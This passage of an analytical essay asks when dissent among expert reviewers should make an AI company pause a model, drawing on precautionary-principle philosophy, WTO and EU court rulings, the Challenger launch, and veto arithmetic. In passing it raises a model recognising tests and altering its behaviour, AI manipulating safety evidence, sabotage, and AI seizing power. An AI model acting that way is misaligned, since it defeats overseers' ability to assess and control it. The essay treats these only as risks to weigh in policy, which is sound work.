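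About 35 scientists, lawyers, policymakers and environmentalists wrote a more demanding version of the precautionary principle at the Wingspread conference in 1998. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles*, they held that when an activity threatens to harm health or the environment, people should take precautions even if science has not fully established cause and effect. They also wanted those who might be affected to be involved in the decision, and decision-makers to consider every alternative, including not going ahead.

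The ten reviewers would easily meet the Wingspread trigger, but so would a panel with no dissenters. The eight in the majority already accept a one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe, which is surely a threat of harm. A company that followed this version would have to take precautions with almost every powerful model, whether or not anyone disagreed. But the precaution needn't be a pause, since the safeguards Anthropic added to Claude Opus 4 when it couldn't rule out a danger would also count.

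Disagreement matters more under the philosopher David Resnik's precautionary rule, which calls for reasonable measures against threats that are both serious and plausible. A threat is plausible if there are good scientific arguments for it, such as an analogy with a known case. Someone can find a threat plausible and still think it will almost certainly never happen. If two qualified reviewers can explain how a model might cause a catastrophe, that is good evidence that the threat is plausible, even if their colleagues think it very unlikely. Whether a pause is a reasonable response then depends partly on its cost, its likely effect, and whether the company has treated similar threats in the same way.

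Other philosophers have tried to turn precaution into a decision rule that needs no probabilities. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the difficulty with an example from the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson. A lake is dying, and scientists disagree about whether adding iron acetate would save it, but they agree that the chemical would harm animals that drink from the lake. The example scores the death of the lake as −12 and the harm to the animals as −5.

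| | Only the chemical can save the lake | The lake will recover anyway | The lake will die anyway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add the chemical | −5 | −5 | −17 |
| Do nothing | −12 | 0 | −12 |

Under a rule called maximin, people choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Here they would do nothing, since −12 is better than −17. Under minimax regret, they choose the option with the smallest maximum regret, where regret is how much better the other option would have turned out. Adding the chemical could cause a regret of at most 5 and doing nothing could cause a regret of 7, so people following this rule would add it. Hansson thinks maximin is the properly cautious rule because precaution means avoiding the worst case. Other scholars prefer minimax regret because it gives some weight to lost benefits.

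A company can't settle whether to pause just by deciding to be cautious, because two cautious rules can lead to opposite decisions from the same expert opinions. Neither rule depends on how many experts hold each opinion. If the scientists who expect the lake to die anyway changed their minds, maximin would require adding the chemical instead, even if only one scientist had ever held that view. A company that adopted maximin would therefore give a lone dissenter about as much power as a trigger rule would.

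### Hormones in beef

Courts and tribunals have had to decide how much a minority of experts can justify. The most relevant rulings come from a long World Trade Organization (WTO) dispute about beef. The European Communities, which later became part of the EU, banned meat from cattle treated with growth hormones, and the United States and Canada challenged the ban. Under WTO rules, a country that restricts imports to protect health must normally base the restriction on a risk assessment.

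In *EC–Hormones* (1998), the WTO Appellate Body, which heard appeals in trade disputes, decided that a risk assessment could include minority scientific opinions as well as the mainstream view. It said that governments usually follow mainstream science, but that a responsible government may also act in good faith on a divergent opinion from "qualified and respected sources", especially when the danger is life-threatening and seems clear and imminent. It added that disagreement among qualified scientists who have investigated the particular issue may itself indicate scientific uncertainty.

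The Europeans lost anyway. Dr Lucier, one of the experts who advised on the case, had estimated that about 110,000 of every million women would get breast cancer, one of them from eating meat treated with the hormones. The WTO Appellate Body calculated in a footnote that this could mean up to 371 cancers in the EU, which is probably about twice what his estimate implied, because the calculation applied a rate for women to the whole population. But the Appellate Body gave his opinion little weight because he had not carried out or supervised any studies of hormone residues in this kind of meat. Scientists who had studied the residues had concluded that the hormones were safe if farmers used them properly.

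The Europeans also relied on research showing that the hormones could cause cancer. The tribunal accepted that this research was relevant but found it too general, because it didn't examine the small amounts left in meat.

In an AI company, a reviewer who distrusts all advanced models has something like the general cancer research, while one who has tested the model in question has done the equivalent of studying the meat. But Dr Lucier may have been right, and a new model may be only weeks old. A company that demands specific studies therefore has to give its dissenters the time and access to do them, and it should ask the majority for specific evidence too.

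The ruling also dealt with misuse. A lower panel had thought that a risk assessment should leave out the danger that farmers would overdose cattle with a hormone and inspectors would miss it. The WTO Appellate Body disagreed, because an assessment should cover the harm people might suffer in the real world. But the Europeans had only shown that misuse was possible, not assessed how much harm it would do. Similarly, a reviewer may reasonably object to an AI model because criminals might get round its safeguards, but the objection is much stronger if the reviewer has tried to get round them.

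### What a minority view must show

The Europeans kept their ban, now citing 17 new studies, and the United States and Canada kept the trade penalties they had imposed in response. The dispute returned to the WTO Appellate Body, which explained in *Continued Suspension* (2008) how a panel should review a ban based on a minority scientific view without having to decide whether that view is right. The view must come from a qualified and respected source, and the work behind it must be rigorous enough to count as legitimate science. The reasoning must also be coherent, and the results must be strong enough to justify the ban.

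The lower panel had consulted six scientists and had sometimes followed the majority. The tribunal thought that automatically giving the majority more weight was "too rigid an approach". Some of the disagreement was about whether the hormone oestradiol had a safe dose. Dr Cogliano, one of the six, said that neither side had demonstrated its position, and that the two sides were interpreting the evidence using different assumptions. Counting the experts on each side would have been a poor way to decide between untested assumptions.

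The tribunal overturned the panel's findings but did not decide whether the new ban was lawful. So the ruling contains a test for minority views but no example of a view that passed. That may not change soon, because in December 2019 the tribunal lost the three-member quorum it needs to decide appeals, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The World Trade Organization's (WTO's) Appellate Body*.

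WTO members can also restrict imports provisionally when there is too little evidence for an adequate risk assessment. The Europeans argued that a respectable minority view could be enough to show that the evidence was insufficient. The WTO Appellate Body replied that scientific controversy "in itself is not enough", because a government can often assess a risk well even when scientists disagree. But it allowed a government to act provisionally on a qualified and respected view if that view casts so much doubt on the link between the evidence and the conclusions that nobody can make a sufficiently objective assessment.

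For an AI company, this would mean asking what the dissenters object to. If they accept that the tests are sound but find the results more worrying than their colleagues do, the company can assess the risk using both opinions. But if they have good reason to think the model recognised the tests and changed its behaviour in response, the results may be worthless, and the company no longer has an assessment to rely on. The case for a pause is then much stronger, even if only two out of ten reviewers object on these grounds.

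A government that acts provisionally has to keep looking for the missing evidence and review the restriction within a reasonable time. It should identify the gaps and say how it plans to fill them, though it doesn't have to guarantee that the research will succeed. This requirement is very close to an inquiry rule, except that disagreement alone does not trigger it.

WTO law permits governments to take precautions but doesn't require them to. A company doesn't need permission to pause its own model, but it can use the standard in these rulings to judge when a minority's warning is good enough to act on.

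### Antibiotics in animal feed

A European court dealt with a case in which the authorities' own scientific advisers opposed a ban. Segnana (2002), in *The Precautionary Principle*, describes how farmers used an antibiotic called virginiamycin to make animals grow faster. A Danish veterinary laboratory warned that bacteria in the animals could become resistant to it and related drugs, and that the resistance could spread to people. The EU's scientific committee on animal nutrition replied that there was no immediate risk to public health in Denmark and that the Danish data did not justify a ban. It wanted figures on how much resistance passed from animals to people. Denmark then submitted a study on live rats, but the committee said it contained nothing new.

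The Council of the EU, which represents the member governments, banned virginiamycin and three other antibiotics from animal feed in December 1998. Pfizer, the world's only producer of virginiamycin, challenged the ban in court. In *Pfizer v Council* (2002), the EU's Court of First Instance rejected all of Pfizer's claims, according to a summary by the UN Environment Programme.

The court held that the authorities did not have to prove that the danger was real, or wait for people to be harmed. But they could not take "a purely hypothetical approach to the risk", based on scientifically untested conjecture. They had to get as thorough a scientific assessment as the circumstances allowed. They could depart from their committee's opinion if they gave reasons of at least the same scientific standard. The court took into account that antibiotic resistance is virtually irreversible, which made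 it reasonable to protect drugs that doctors did not yet use much.

The Pfizer ruling is a good precedent for a chief executive who wants to side with two dissenters against eight of their colleagues. But she would need to explain what the majority had missed, in as much technical detail as the majority had given, and not just say that some of her staff were frightened.

It is less clear how strictly the court enforced this standard. In a companion case, the authorities had not asked the committee for an opinion on bacitracin zinc, another of the four antibiotics. The court upheld the ban anyway, because the authorities had opinions on the other antibiotics and reliable reports on resistance in general.

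The court also let the authorities overrule scientists on the grounds that deciding how much risk society should accept was a job for institutions with democratic legitimacy and political responsibility. The committee's members had scientific legitimacy but neither of these. An AI company's chief executive has no democratic mandate either, so she can't use this argument to justify accepting a risk on the public's behalf.

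### Sunstein's objection

The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that strong versions of the precautionary principle are paralysing because they forbid every option, including doing nothing. Sandin and colleagues discuss the example of a poor country that bans a pesticide as a precaution. Its crops might then fail and people might starve, and the country should take precautions against that too. Sunstein thinks the principle seems to offer guidance only because people notice some of the risks and overlook the others.

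His objection applies well to AI. Releasing a model might lead to a cyberattack, but pausing it might leave hospitals and power companies without a tool to defend themselves. If a company must avoid every serious but uncertain threat, it can neither release the model nor pause it.

A trigger rule has the same problem. If serious disagreement about the danger of releasing a model is enough to require a pause, then serious disagreement about the danger of pausing should be enough to forbid one. Experts will often disagree about both, so the rule would often require and forbid the same pause.

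Sandin and colleagues reply that the principle does not require action against dangers for which there is no evidence, and that they could find no authoritative version that does. To avoid absurd results, a company or government could also ignore any risk below a very low limit. Sandin and colleagues imagine a food additive with a one in 10^19 chance of giving someone cancer over a lifetime, which nobody needs to worry about. Applying a limit like this is easier than estimating a risk precisely, because people only have to agree on whether the risk is above or below it. If the limit were one in a million, all ten reviewers would agree that their model's risk was above it, even though their estimates differ by a factor of a hundred.

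They also argue that any decision rule leads to bad decisions when people consider only some of the consequences, so they would apply precaution to the precautionary measures themselves. This is sensible, but by saying it they concede a good deal to Sunstein. A company that takes the dangers of a pause as seriously as the dangers of release is comparing risks, and if both are serious, it can't use the principle to choose between them. Hansson, one of the co-authors, has since accepted that when two top priorities conflict, people need another decision principle as well. But he thinks acting on incomplete evidence is ordinary, as when an engineer closes a lift because of weak signs of damage to its cables.

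Another reply is to limit precaution to the cases where it makes most sense. In 2006 the philosopher Stephen Gardiner defended using maximin when nobody has reliable probabilities, the possible outcomes are realistic, and the options it rejects could have unacceptable outcomes. People must also care relatively little about gains above the minimum that maximin guarantees. He gives buying insurance as an everyday example.

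The hundredfold gap between the ten reviewers' estimates suggests that nobody has reliable probabilities, so disagreement helps satisfy one of Gardiner's conditions. The condition about gains is harder to satisfy, because people may care a lot about what a powerful model could do for medicine or science. But a month's pause gives up only a month of those gains, while a permanent ban gives up all of them, so a short pause is much easier to defend on his terms. Pausing must also guarantee a tolerable result, which it wouldn't if a rival were about to release something equally dangerous.

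Daniel Steel answers this problem in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2014) by requiring consistency. A version of the principle used to justify a precaution must not also forbid it. A company that treats two reviewers' plausible account of a cyberattack as enough reason to stop a release would have to give the same weight to an equally plausible account of how the pause could lead to disaster. Sunstein's paralysis arises only if both accounts exist, and the company then needs a version that demands stronger evidence, so that at least one option remains open. Steel also says people should choose the least burdensome precaution that passes this test. Restricting a model to trusted users might therefore be better than pausing it, if that dealt with the dissenters' concern.

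Sunstein's objection succeeds against rules that treat any threat, or any disagreement about one, as a reason to stop. The replies successfully defend the precautionary principle, but they do so by requiring evidence that a threat is plausible and applying the same standard to the dangers of a pause. Sunstein himself supports a narrower principle for avoiding catastrophes. His worry that pausing and continuing both carry risks is also less serious for a brief pause of one model. It is hard to see how a two-week delay would cause a disaster comparable to the one the dissenters fear, though a two-year delay might.

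### Cautious beliefs and cautious actions

Martin Peterson, another of Sandin's co-authors, asked in 2007 whether the precautionary principle should guide people's actions or their beliefs. He had already argued that it doesn't work as a rule for action. If people must always choose the option less likely to end in catastrophe, they can never accept even a slightly higher chance of one in return for a very large benefit. Peterson preferred to apply precaution to beliefs. When decision-makers are unsure, he thought, it is better for them to believe wrongly that something is dangerous than to believe wrongly that it is safe.

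The philosopher Hans Jonas had earlier made a similar recommendation, to give pessimistic forecasts more weight than optimistic ones. Critics of this approach reply that systematically discounting the evidence on one side distorts people's picture of the world, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Its defenders answer that regulators, unlike other scientists, are mainly trying to prevent harm.

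It seems better for an AI company to keep caution out of its risk estimates and apply it when deciding what to do. Sandin and colleagues describe a cautious decision-maker who gives the same evidence the same weight as anyone else would, but needs less of it before acting. The WTO Appellate Body took a similar view of risk assessments. A government that wants more protection may need to do different research, but its preference must not determine the results.

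A company that builds caution into both its risk estimate and its risk limit can count it twice. Suppose it is willing to accept a 1% risk, and its reviewers' best estimate is 0.3%. To be safe, the reviewers triple their estimate to 0.9%, and the chief executive, without telling them, halves the limit to 0.5%. Either precaution alone would allow the release, but together they stop it. The company will now pause any model whose risk, by the reviewers' best estimate, is above about 0.17%, a sixth of what it meant to accept, though nobody decided it should be that strict.

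To avoid this, the company should ask all ten reviewers for their best estimates and have them state any safety margin separately. It can then decide how cautious to be just once, when it sets the limit.

### What a pause is worth

A simple calculation can help to set that limit. Suppose that pausing the model would cost 1 billion dollars, the catastrophe would do 500 billion dollars of damage, and a review during the pause would avert half the risk by finding and fixing problems. These figures are invented. On average, the pause is worth its cost if:

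risk × 1/2 × $500 billion > $1 billion

The pause is therefore worthwhile if the risk is above 1/250, or 0.4%. How the company combines the ten reviewers' estimates determines whether the resulting figure is above that threshold.

| Formula | Pooled risk | Average damage averted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 2.08% | $5.2 billion | Pause |
| Geometric mean of odds | about 0.26% | about $0.6 billion | Proceed |
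| Median | 0.1% | $0.25 billion | Proceed |

The results are the same with only one dissenter, though the average damage averted under the arithmetic mean falls to about 2.7 billion dollars. But changing the other figures can change the results. If the catastrophe would do 5 trillion dollars of damage, the break-even risk falls to 0.04%, and a pause is worth its cost under all three formulas. If the pause would cost 6 billion dollars instead of 1 billion, the break-even risk rises to 2.4%, and a pause isn't worth its cost under any of them.

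Disagreement can also affect how much risk the review would avert. If all ten reviewers had said 2.08% after checking one another's work, there might be little left to discover. A review that averted only a tenth of the risk would raise the break-even point to 2%, so the pause would barely be worthwhile. When reviewers disagree about something a test could settle, a review may avert far more than a tenth of the risk, so the case for pausing is stronger even if the average estimate is the same.

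The calculation adds up everyone's losses, but a company may count only its own. If it expected to bear $20 billion of the $500 billion in damage, its break-even risk would be 10%, equal to the dissenters' estimate. It would then proceed under all three formulas, leaving other people to bear most of the risk.

The calculation also treats a catastrophe as just a large financial loss. Money can't bring back the dead, and some disasters would leave nobody able to recover. A company can end a pause whenever it likes, but it may be unable to recall a model once others have copied it. These are good reasons to pause even when the risk is well below 0.4%.

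Rivals' actions during the pause could instead raise the break-even risk. If the delay let a less careful company take the lead, adding half a percentage point to the chance of an equally bad catastrophe, the average cost of pausing would rise by 2.5 billion dollars and the break-even risk would rise to 1.4%. Under the arithmetic mean, the company would still pause if there were two dissenters, but no longer if there were only one. If its pause persuaded rivals to slow down too, the break-even risk could fall below 0.4%.

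## Who has to convince whom: proof of safety or proof of danger

A break-even calculation helps only if the reviewers can agree on a risk to put into it. When they can't, the burden of proof may decide whether the company pauses. Suppose the company won't release a model with a risk above 1%, and treats a claim about the risk as established when at least nine of its ten reviewers accept it. If eight think the risk is below 1% and two think it is above, neither claim is established. With the same test results and the same opinions, the company pauses if it has to show that the model is safe, and goes ahead if the dissenters have to show that it is dangerous.

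The burden of proof matters only when neither side meets the standard of proof. If six reviewers were enough to establish a claim, the eight would have established theirs, and the company could release the model whichever side had the burden. A company can therefore accept the burden and still give dissenters very little, by setting a low standard for itself. It can also set too high a standard for the dissenters. If they had to show that a catastrophe was more likely than not, they would fail by their own estimate of 10%.

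### The night before the Challenger launch

People can reverse the burden of proof without noticing. The space shuttle Challenger broke apart just over a minute after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. The evening before, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the shuttle's booster rockets, had advised NASA not to launch. The report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident includes testimony from both sides about how that advice changed.

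The engineers worried about the O-rings, rubber seals that kept hot gas from escaping through the joints of the boosters. Forecasters expected about 26°F (−3°C) at launch. The coldest O-rings on any earlier flight had been at 53°F (12°C), and on that flight gas had got past the first of the two seals in a joint on each booster, leaving jet-black grease behind. Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers, blamed the cold, because cold rubber is harder and takes longer to seal a gap. He compared it to shoving a brick into a crack instead of a sponge. Thiokol's vice president of engineering, Robert Lund, recommended not launching with O-rings colder than 53°F.

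NASA's managers questioned the evidence, and some of their objections were reasonable. Gas had also got past a seal on a flight launched at 75°F, so cold couldn't be the only cause. O-rings had sealed in two tests at 30°F, though not in a real joint. Boisjoly replied that the leak on the warm flight had been much smaller, but when someone asked him to quantify his concern, he couldn't. Since the previous October, he had been trying to get data on how well the rubber sprang back. George Hardy of NASA said he was appalled at Thiokol's recommendation but wouldn't launch against it.

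Thiokol asked for five minutes to confer in private and took about thirty. Boisjoly and his colleague Arnold Thompson kept arguing against the launch until they decided nobody was listening. A senior manager told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat, and four managers, including Lund, made the final decision. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's representative at the launch site, told the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident that when Thiokol rejoined the call, it recommended a launch because it had found the influence of temperature "inconclusive".

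The evidence stayed inconclusive all evening, but Thiokol went from treating that as a reason to wait, because no shuttle had flown in such cold, to treating it as a reason to launch. Lund testified that Thiokol had always had to show NASA it was ready to fly, but that night "we had to prove to them that we weren't ready". He didn't realise until several days later that the roles had switched.

Thiokol could not have found the proof it was looking for. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission, pointed out to Boisjoly that if he had proved that all the seals would fail, he would have been wrong, because five of them held. In 1989 the statisticians Siddhartha Dalal, Edward Fowlkes and Bruce Hoadley used records of earlier flights to estimate that the chance of a catastrophic O-ring failure was at least 13% at 31°F, compared with about 2% at 60°F. A 13% risk is a very good reason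 to wait for warmer weather, even though it is far from proof that a shuttle will be lost.

Challenger is a favorable example for people who object to launches, because nobody holds an inquiry when engineers object and the flight goes well. The commission's chairman also said that almost all of Thiokol's engineers opposed the launch. The officials with the final say never heard about this opposition, a failure that NASA's later rules on dissent address.

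The burden of proof could easily switch at an AI company, because nobody has to change a rule for that to happen. Reviewers might begin a meeting by asking whether the evidence is good enough to release a model and end it by asking whether the objectors can prove that anything is wrong, especially if the company has already announced a release date. Somebody is more likely to notice the switch if the company writes down before the meeting who has to show what.

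### A prohibition until scientists agree

The most demanding proposal for AI puts the burden of proof on anyone who wants to build superintelligence. The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, launched in October 2025, calls for a prohibition on developing it. The prohibition would end only once the public strongly supported the work and there was a "broad scientific consensus" that developers would do it safely and keep the result under control. More than 70,000 people have signed, including Bengio and another pioneer of deep learning, Geoffrey Hinton.

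Under this rule, superintelligence stays off limits as long as scientists disagree about whether it is dangerous, even if none of them has discovered a danger. The AI researcher Stuart Russell, who signed the statement, argues in its press release that the proposal is "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", but a requirement for adequate safety measures (Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*). He is right if some set of safety measures would persuade most scientists, but the proposal is a ban if nothing would persuade them.

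Whether expert disagreement justifies a pause can depend on which side has the burden of proof, as a 2023 survey of AI researchers shows. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues report in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that 38% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance of an outcome about as bad as extinction if AI came to outperform people at every task. The other 62% presumably thought it less likely. Neither group is large enough to be a consensus, so a rule that requires consensus on safety would forbid superintelligence, while a rule that requires consensus on danger would permit it.

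The signatories don't define "broad". One possible standard comes from climate science, where John Cook and colleagues found in 2013 that 97% of scientific papers taking a position on the cause of recent global warming attributed it to people. But climate scientists had decades of measurements, and nobody can measure a superintelligence before it is built. "Safely" needs a definition too, because researchers who all put the risk at 1% could still disagree about whether that was safe.

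The result would also depend on who took part in the poll. In Field's survey, safety researchers were much more doubtful than industry respondents that people can always turn off a misbehaving AI. A poll of safety researchers would probably keep the prohibition in force longer than a poll of the people who build the models, although neither group in the survey was close to agreeing that AI is controllable.

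Experts could also disagree about which models the prohibition covers. The statement's preamble describes superintelligence as AI that significantly outperforms all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks, while Hardin defines it as AI that outperforms them at most such tasks. A model might meet Hardin's definition years before it meets the preamble's. If a developer could continue until somebody proved its model was a superintelligence, the burden of proof would fall again on the people worried about it.

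Scher and colleagues, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, avoid this problem by limiting computing power instead, which inspectors can check more easily than intelligence. Their draft treaty, led by the United States and China, would prohibit training any new model with more than 10^24 arithmetic operations and require monitoring above 10^22. But the limit is only about a quarter of what the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its R1 model, in public use since early 2025. Scher and colleagues chose a low limit because nobody knows how much training makes a model dangerous, and they think setting it too high would be far worse than setting it too low. The United States and China would at first be the only members of the council governing the agreement, so those two governments would probably decide when scientists had agreed.

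The case for such a strict rule is that nobody could correct the mistake afterward. Scher and colleagues point out that governments already require stringent protection against much smaller risks, as in the nuclear industry, where an accident would kill far fewer people. Some of the public also supports putting the burden of proof on developers. In a US poll that the Future of Life Institute released with the statement, 64% thought nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable. The institute was campaigning for that policy, which is a reason for some caution about the poll, but it is reasonable for the people who would bear the risk to want a say in who has to prove what.

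A serious objection is that sometimes the only way to prove a technology safe is to use it. In 2019 OpenAI hesitated to release the full version of its language model GPT-2 because it didn't know how the model would affect society. Altman (2026), in *Our principles*, calls that worry misplaced, a rare admission of a false alarm by a developer. OpenAI learned this by releasing larger and larger versions over several months and watching what people did with them. It could hardly have obtained a scientific consensus first, since much of the evidence came from the releases. The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky argued more generally in *Searching for Safety* (1988) that if nobody may try anything without a guarantee against error, people lose the chance to learn from small errors.

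Learning this way works only if people can survive the errors. If OpenAI had been wrong about GPT-2, the result would probably have been more spam and fake news. A developer can't release a superintelligence to find out whether it will take over, though it may learn something from weaker models.

### A strong argument and someone to judge it

Anthropic also puts the burden on developers in its industry-wide recommendations, but it doesn't ask for consensus. Once a model reaches a dangerous level of ability, its developer should make "a strong argument" that a specified kind of harm is unlikely. For a model that could help people with a basic technical education make chemical or biological weapons, the developer would argue that neither misuse nor theft of the model makes a catastrophe significantly more likely. For a model with extensive access to sensitive systems, the developer would argue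 that the model won't commit sabotage that makes a later catastrophe substantially more likely. At first, showing that the model isn't capable of such sabotage may be enough. Later, when AI does much of the research behind the argument, Anthropic wants the evidence to meet very high standards, because the AI might have manipulated it.

An argument can be strong even if two out of ten reviewers reject it, provided they haven't found a flaw in it. This standard therefore fits an evidence rule much better than a trigger rule. But someone has to judge how strong the argument is. Anthropic acknowledges that developers may have very different ideas of a good risk assessment, and it thinks outside bodies should ultimately decide which arguments are adequate. Until they do, most developers will decide for themselves whether they have met the burden of proof, which makes it a weak constraint.

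OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, also proposes that developers should need structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run on their most advanced models. Ideally this would be a safety case, an organised argument about risk, backed by evidence, of the kind the aviation and nuclear industries use. OpenAI treats safety cases as a goal because each new level of AI ability brings complexity that makes a rigorous argument difficult.

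OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (30 November), by Altman and Brockman, proposes limits on how smart AI becomes, which would place a similar burden on all developers. The limits would rise over time, but a developer would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each one. Downes (2026), in a commentary with the same title, calls this a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. He has a point if the developers judge the safeguards, but his criticism seems too harsh if an independent body does, since a limit that moves only after a successful demonstration can still stop a developer that fails.

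OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, had suggested a way to measure such limits earlier that month. Davidmanheim (2026) reports in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* that Pachocki would base them partly on perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text. He expects models to gain transformative abilities when the logarithm of their perplexity falls to about 0.68 to 0.7, but he doesn't know which abilities. Developers would agree not to cross a limit until they had reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as a successor to today's practice of reading a model's written reasoning.

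This would help with disagreement, because reviewers who can't agree how dangerous a model is may still agree on its score. But Davidmanheim notes a problem with comparing companies. Models divide text into pieces called tokens, and Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which makes each token easier to predict. Suppose two models predict words equally well, with a log-perplexity of 1.40 per word. The figure per token depends on how many tokens each uses:

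1.40 / 2 tokens per word = 0.70

1.40 / 2.5 tokens per word = 0.56

A limit of 0.68 per token would stop the second model but not the first. Developers could avoid this by measuring perplexity per character. They would still have to agree on a limit, and people who disagree about the danger will probably disagree about the limit too.

### Doubt at the top

Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), sets a different test for stopping. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he wants companies to slow down but thinks pausing AI development is neither feasible nor desirable. He gives three reasons: authoritarian states must not get powerful AI first, the benefits are great, and he thinks developers can make it safe. Anthropic would stop, he says, if it changed its mind about the third. Under this test, doubt about whether AI can be made safe isn't a reason to stop, because the company would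 have to conclude that it can't be. Amodei can also believe that developers can make AI safe while thinking that they may fail. As Scher and colleagues note, he has put the chance of a catastrophe on the scale of human civilisation at 10% to 25%.

Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, instead puts the burden of proof on those who want to continue. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) doubts that researchers are only a year or two from knowing, with high confidence, how to make superintelligent AI pursue the goals people intend. He therefore wants to pause AI research and development as soon as possible and negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks failed because China was determined to race, he would resume despite his doubts about safety, but as slowly as he could without losing to China.

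Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares AI developers to someone driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. The driver doesn't know where the edge is, so slowing down isn't enough and the car has to stop. Häggström was especially unimpressed by Anthropic's offer to wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on more capable ones. The comparison explains well why uncertainty can be a reason to stop. But it assumes there is an edge nearby, which is part of what the experts dispute, and it leaves out competing developers, who are Amodei's main reason for continuing.

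### What an unsettled field implies

The supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, *But experts don't all agree about the risks!*, treats wide disagreement as a sign that AI is at a stage like alchemy. Of the three scientists who shared a Turing Award for the work behind modern AI, Hinton and Bengio warn of catastrophe and Yann LeCun dismisses the idea. Yudkowsky and Soares contrast this with the Manhattan Project, where they think practically every scientist would have agreed that a global thermonuclear war could be catastrophic. They argue that the disagreement should worry people, but don't claim that it proves them right.

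The Manhattan Project offers a better comparison. In 1942 Edward Teller suggested that an atomic bomb might set fire to the atmosphere. His colleagues had a theory of nuclear reactions, so they could do calculations to check, and they concluded that it wouldn't happen. The ten reviewers have no such theory to help them decide between 0.1% and 10%. In a field like that, neither side can prove much, so the burden of proof decides far more cases than it would in a mature field.

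But a poor understanding of AI also weakens confident predictions of disaster. Computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) that a forecast can rest on past frequencies, a theory or someone's judgement. There are no past cases of extinction caused by AI and no adequate theory of it, which leaves judgements that nobody can check. Narayanan and Kapoor think a government shouldn't restrict people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. So they put the burden of proof on those who want restrictions, unlike Yudkowsky and Soares, who put it on those who want to build AI.

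In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor propose resilience instead. Society would prepare to withstand and recover from harms it can't predict in detail, for example by strengthening computer security, protecting whistleblowers and requiring companies to report incidents. Many of these measures are useful even if the fears of catastrophe are wrong. Restricting powerful AI to a few companies, by contrast, could concentrate power and leave everyone dependent on those companies' defences.

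The best reply to those who favor resilience is that it works only if people survive to recover. Scher and colleagues accept that humanity could probably survive many of the dangers of AI, including its use in weapons and cyberattacks. But they argue that if AI permanently took power from people, no amount of preparation would help anyone recover.

Narayanan and Kapoor can answer that experts disagree about whether that exception is realistic, while the drawbacks of preventing it are much less speculative. The draft treaty would bar anyone from keeping more than 16 advanced AI chips, worth about half a million dollars in 2025, outside a monitored facility. Its drafters concede that it would give up beneficial uses of AI and create some risk of authoritarian abuse. Those are good reasons to ask for more than a split among experts before imposing a worldwide halt, but not to insist on proof,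 since the only conclusive proof might be the catastrophe itself.

Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is much weaker when a company pauses its own model, because the company isn't restricting anyone else's freedom to build one. If it releases the model, it asks the public to rely on the majority's estimate of 0.1%, which is as hard to check as the dissenters' 10%. It therefore seems fair to put the burden of proof on the company, as long as it can meet that burden with a strong argument and doesn't need everyone to agree. The two dissenters then couldn't stop the release just by remaining unconvinced, but the company would have to wait until it could answer their reasons well enough to satisfy a judge with no stake in the release.

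## How many dissenters it should take to stop work

Everyone able to judge whether a company has answered its dissenters may have a stake in the release. In that case, the company could adopt a veto rule, under which a set number of objections, perhaps only one, stops the work. If the number is too low, the company will pause many harmless models. Raising it too far will let dangerous models through when only one or two people notice the danger.

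### Counting objections

Suppose each of ten reviewers wrongly objects to 5% of acceptably safe models, and their mistakes are independent. The chance that all ten approve a safe model is 0.95^10, or about 60%. If any one reviewer can stop the work, the company will stop work on about 40% of its safe models.

This gets worse as the panel grows. With the same reviewers and the same rule, a panel of five would stop 23% of safe models, a panel of twenty 64%, and a panel of fifty 92%. A company that keeps adding reviewers to be thorough, but still lets any one of them stop the work, will eventually release almost nothing.

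The obvious solution is to require more than one objection. If each of n reviewers objects with probability p, the chance of at least k objections is:

P(at least k) = sum, for j from k to n, of C(n, j) × p^j × (1 − p)^(n − j)

Here C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j reviewers out of n. For two objections out of ten, it is quicker to start from 1 and subtract the chance of no objections and the chance of exactly one:

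1 − 0.95^10 − 10 × 0.05 × 0.95^9 ≈ 0.086

Requiring a second objector therefore cuts false alarms from 40% of safe models to 8.6%. The same formula gives the share of dangerous models that the panel stops, with p as the chance that a reviewer notices a real danger. Suppose the danger is subtle, so that chance is only 20%.

| Objections needed | Safe models stopped | Dangerous models stopped |
|---|---|---|
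| 1 | 40% | 89% |
| 2 | 8.6% | 62% |
| 3 | 1.2% | 32% |

Requiring a second objector before work stops prevents nearly four-fifths of the false alarms, but lets through 27 more of every 100 dangerous models. Requiring three almost eliminates false alarms, but the panel then misses two-thirds of the dangerous models.

Most pauses would still be mistakes if dangerous models are rare. If one model in a hundred is too dangerous, only about one pause in 45 under the one-objection rule would involve a dangerous model. Requiring two objections raises that to about one in 15, and requiring three raises it to more than one in five. The one-objection rule catches far more dangerous models than the others, but staff who have watched dozens of vetoes turn out to be unnecessary may stop taking them seriously.

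Reviewers might also object more readily once they know that one objection can't stop a release. If this raised each reviewer's false alarm rate from 5% to 10%, the two-objection rule would stop 26% of safe models, and the company would lose much of the benefit it hoped to gain from the rule.

### Reviewers who make the same mistakes

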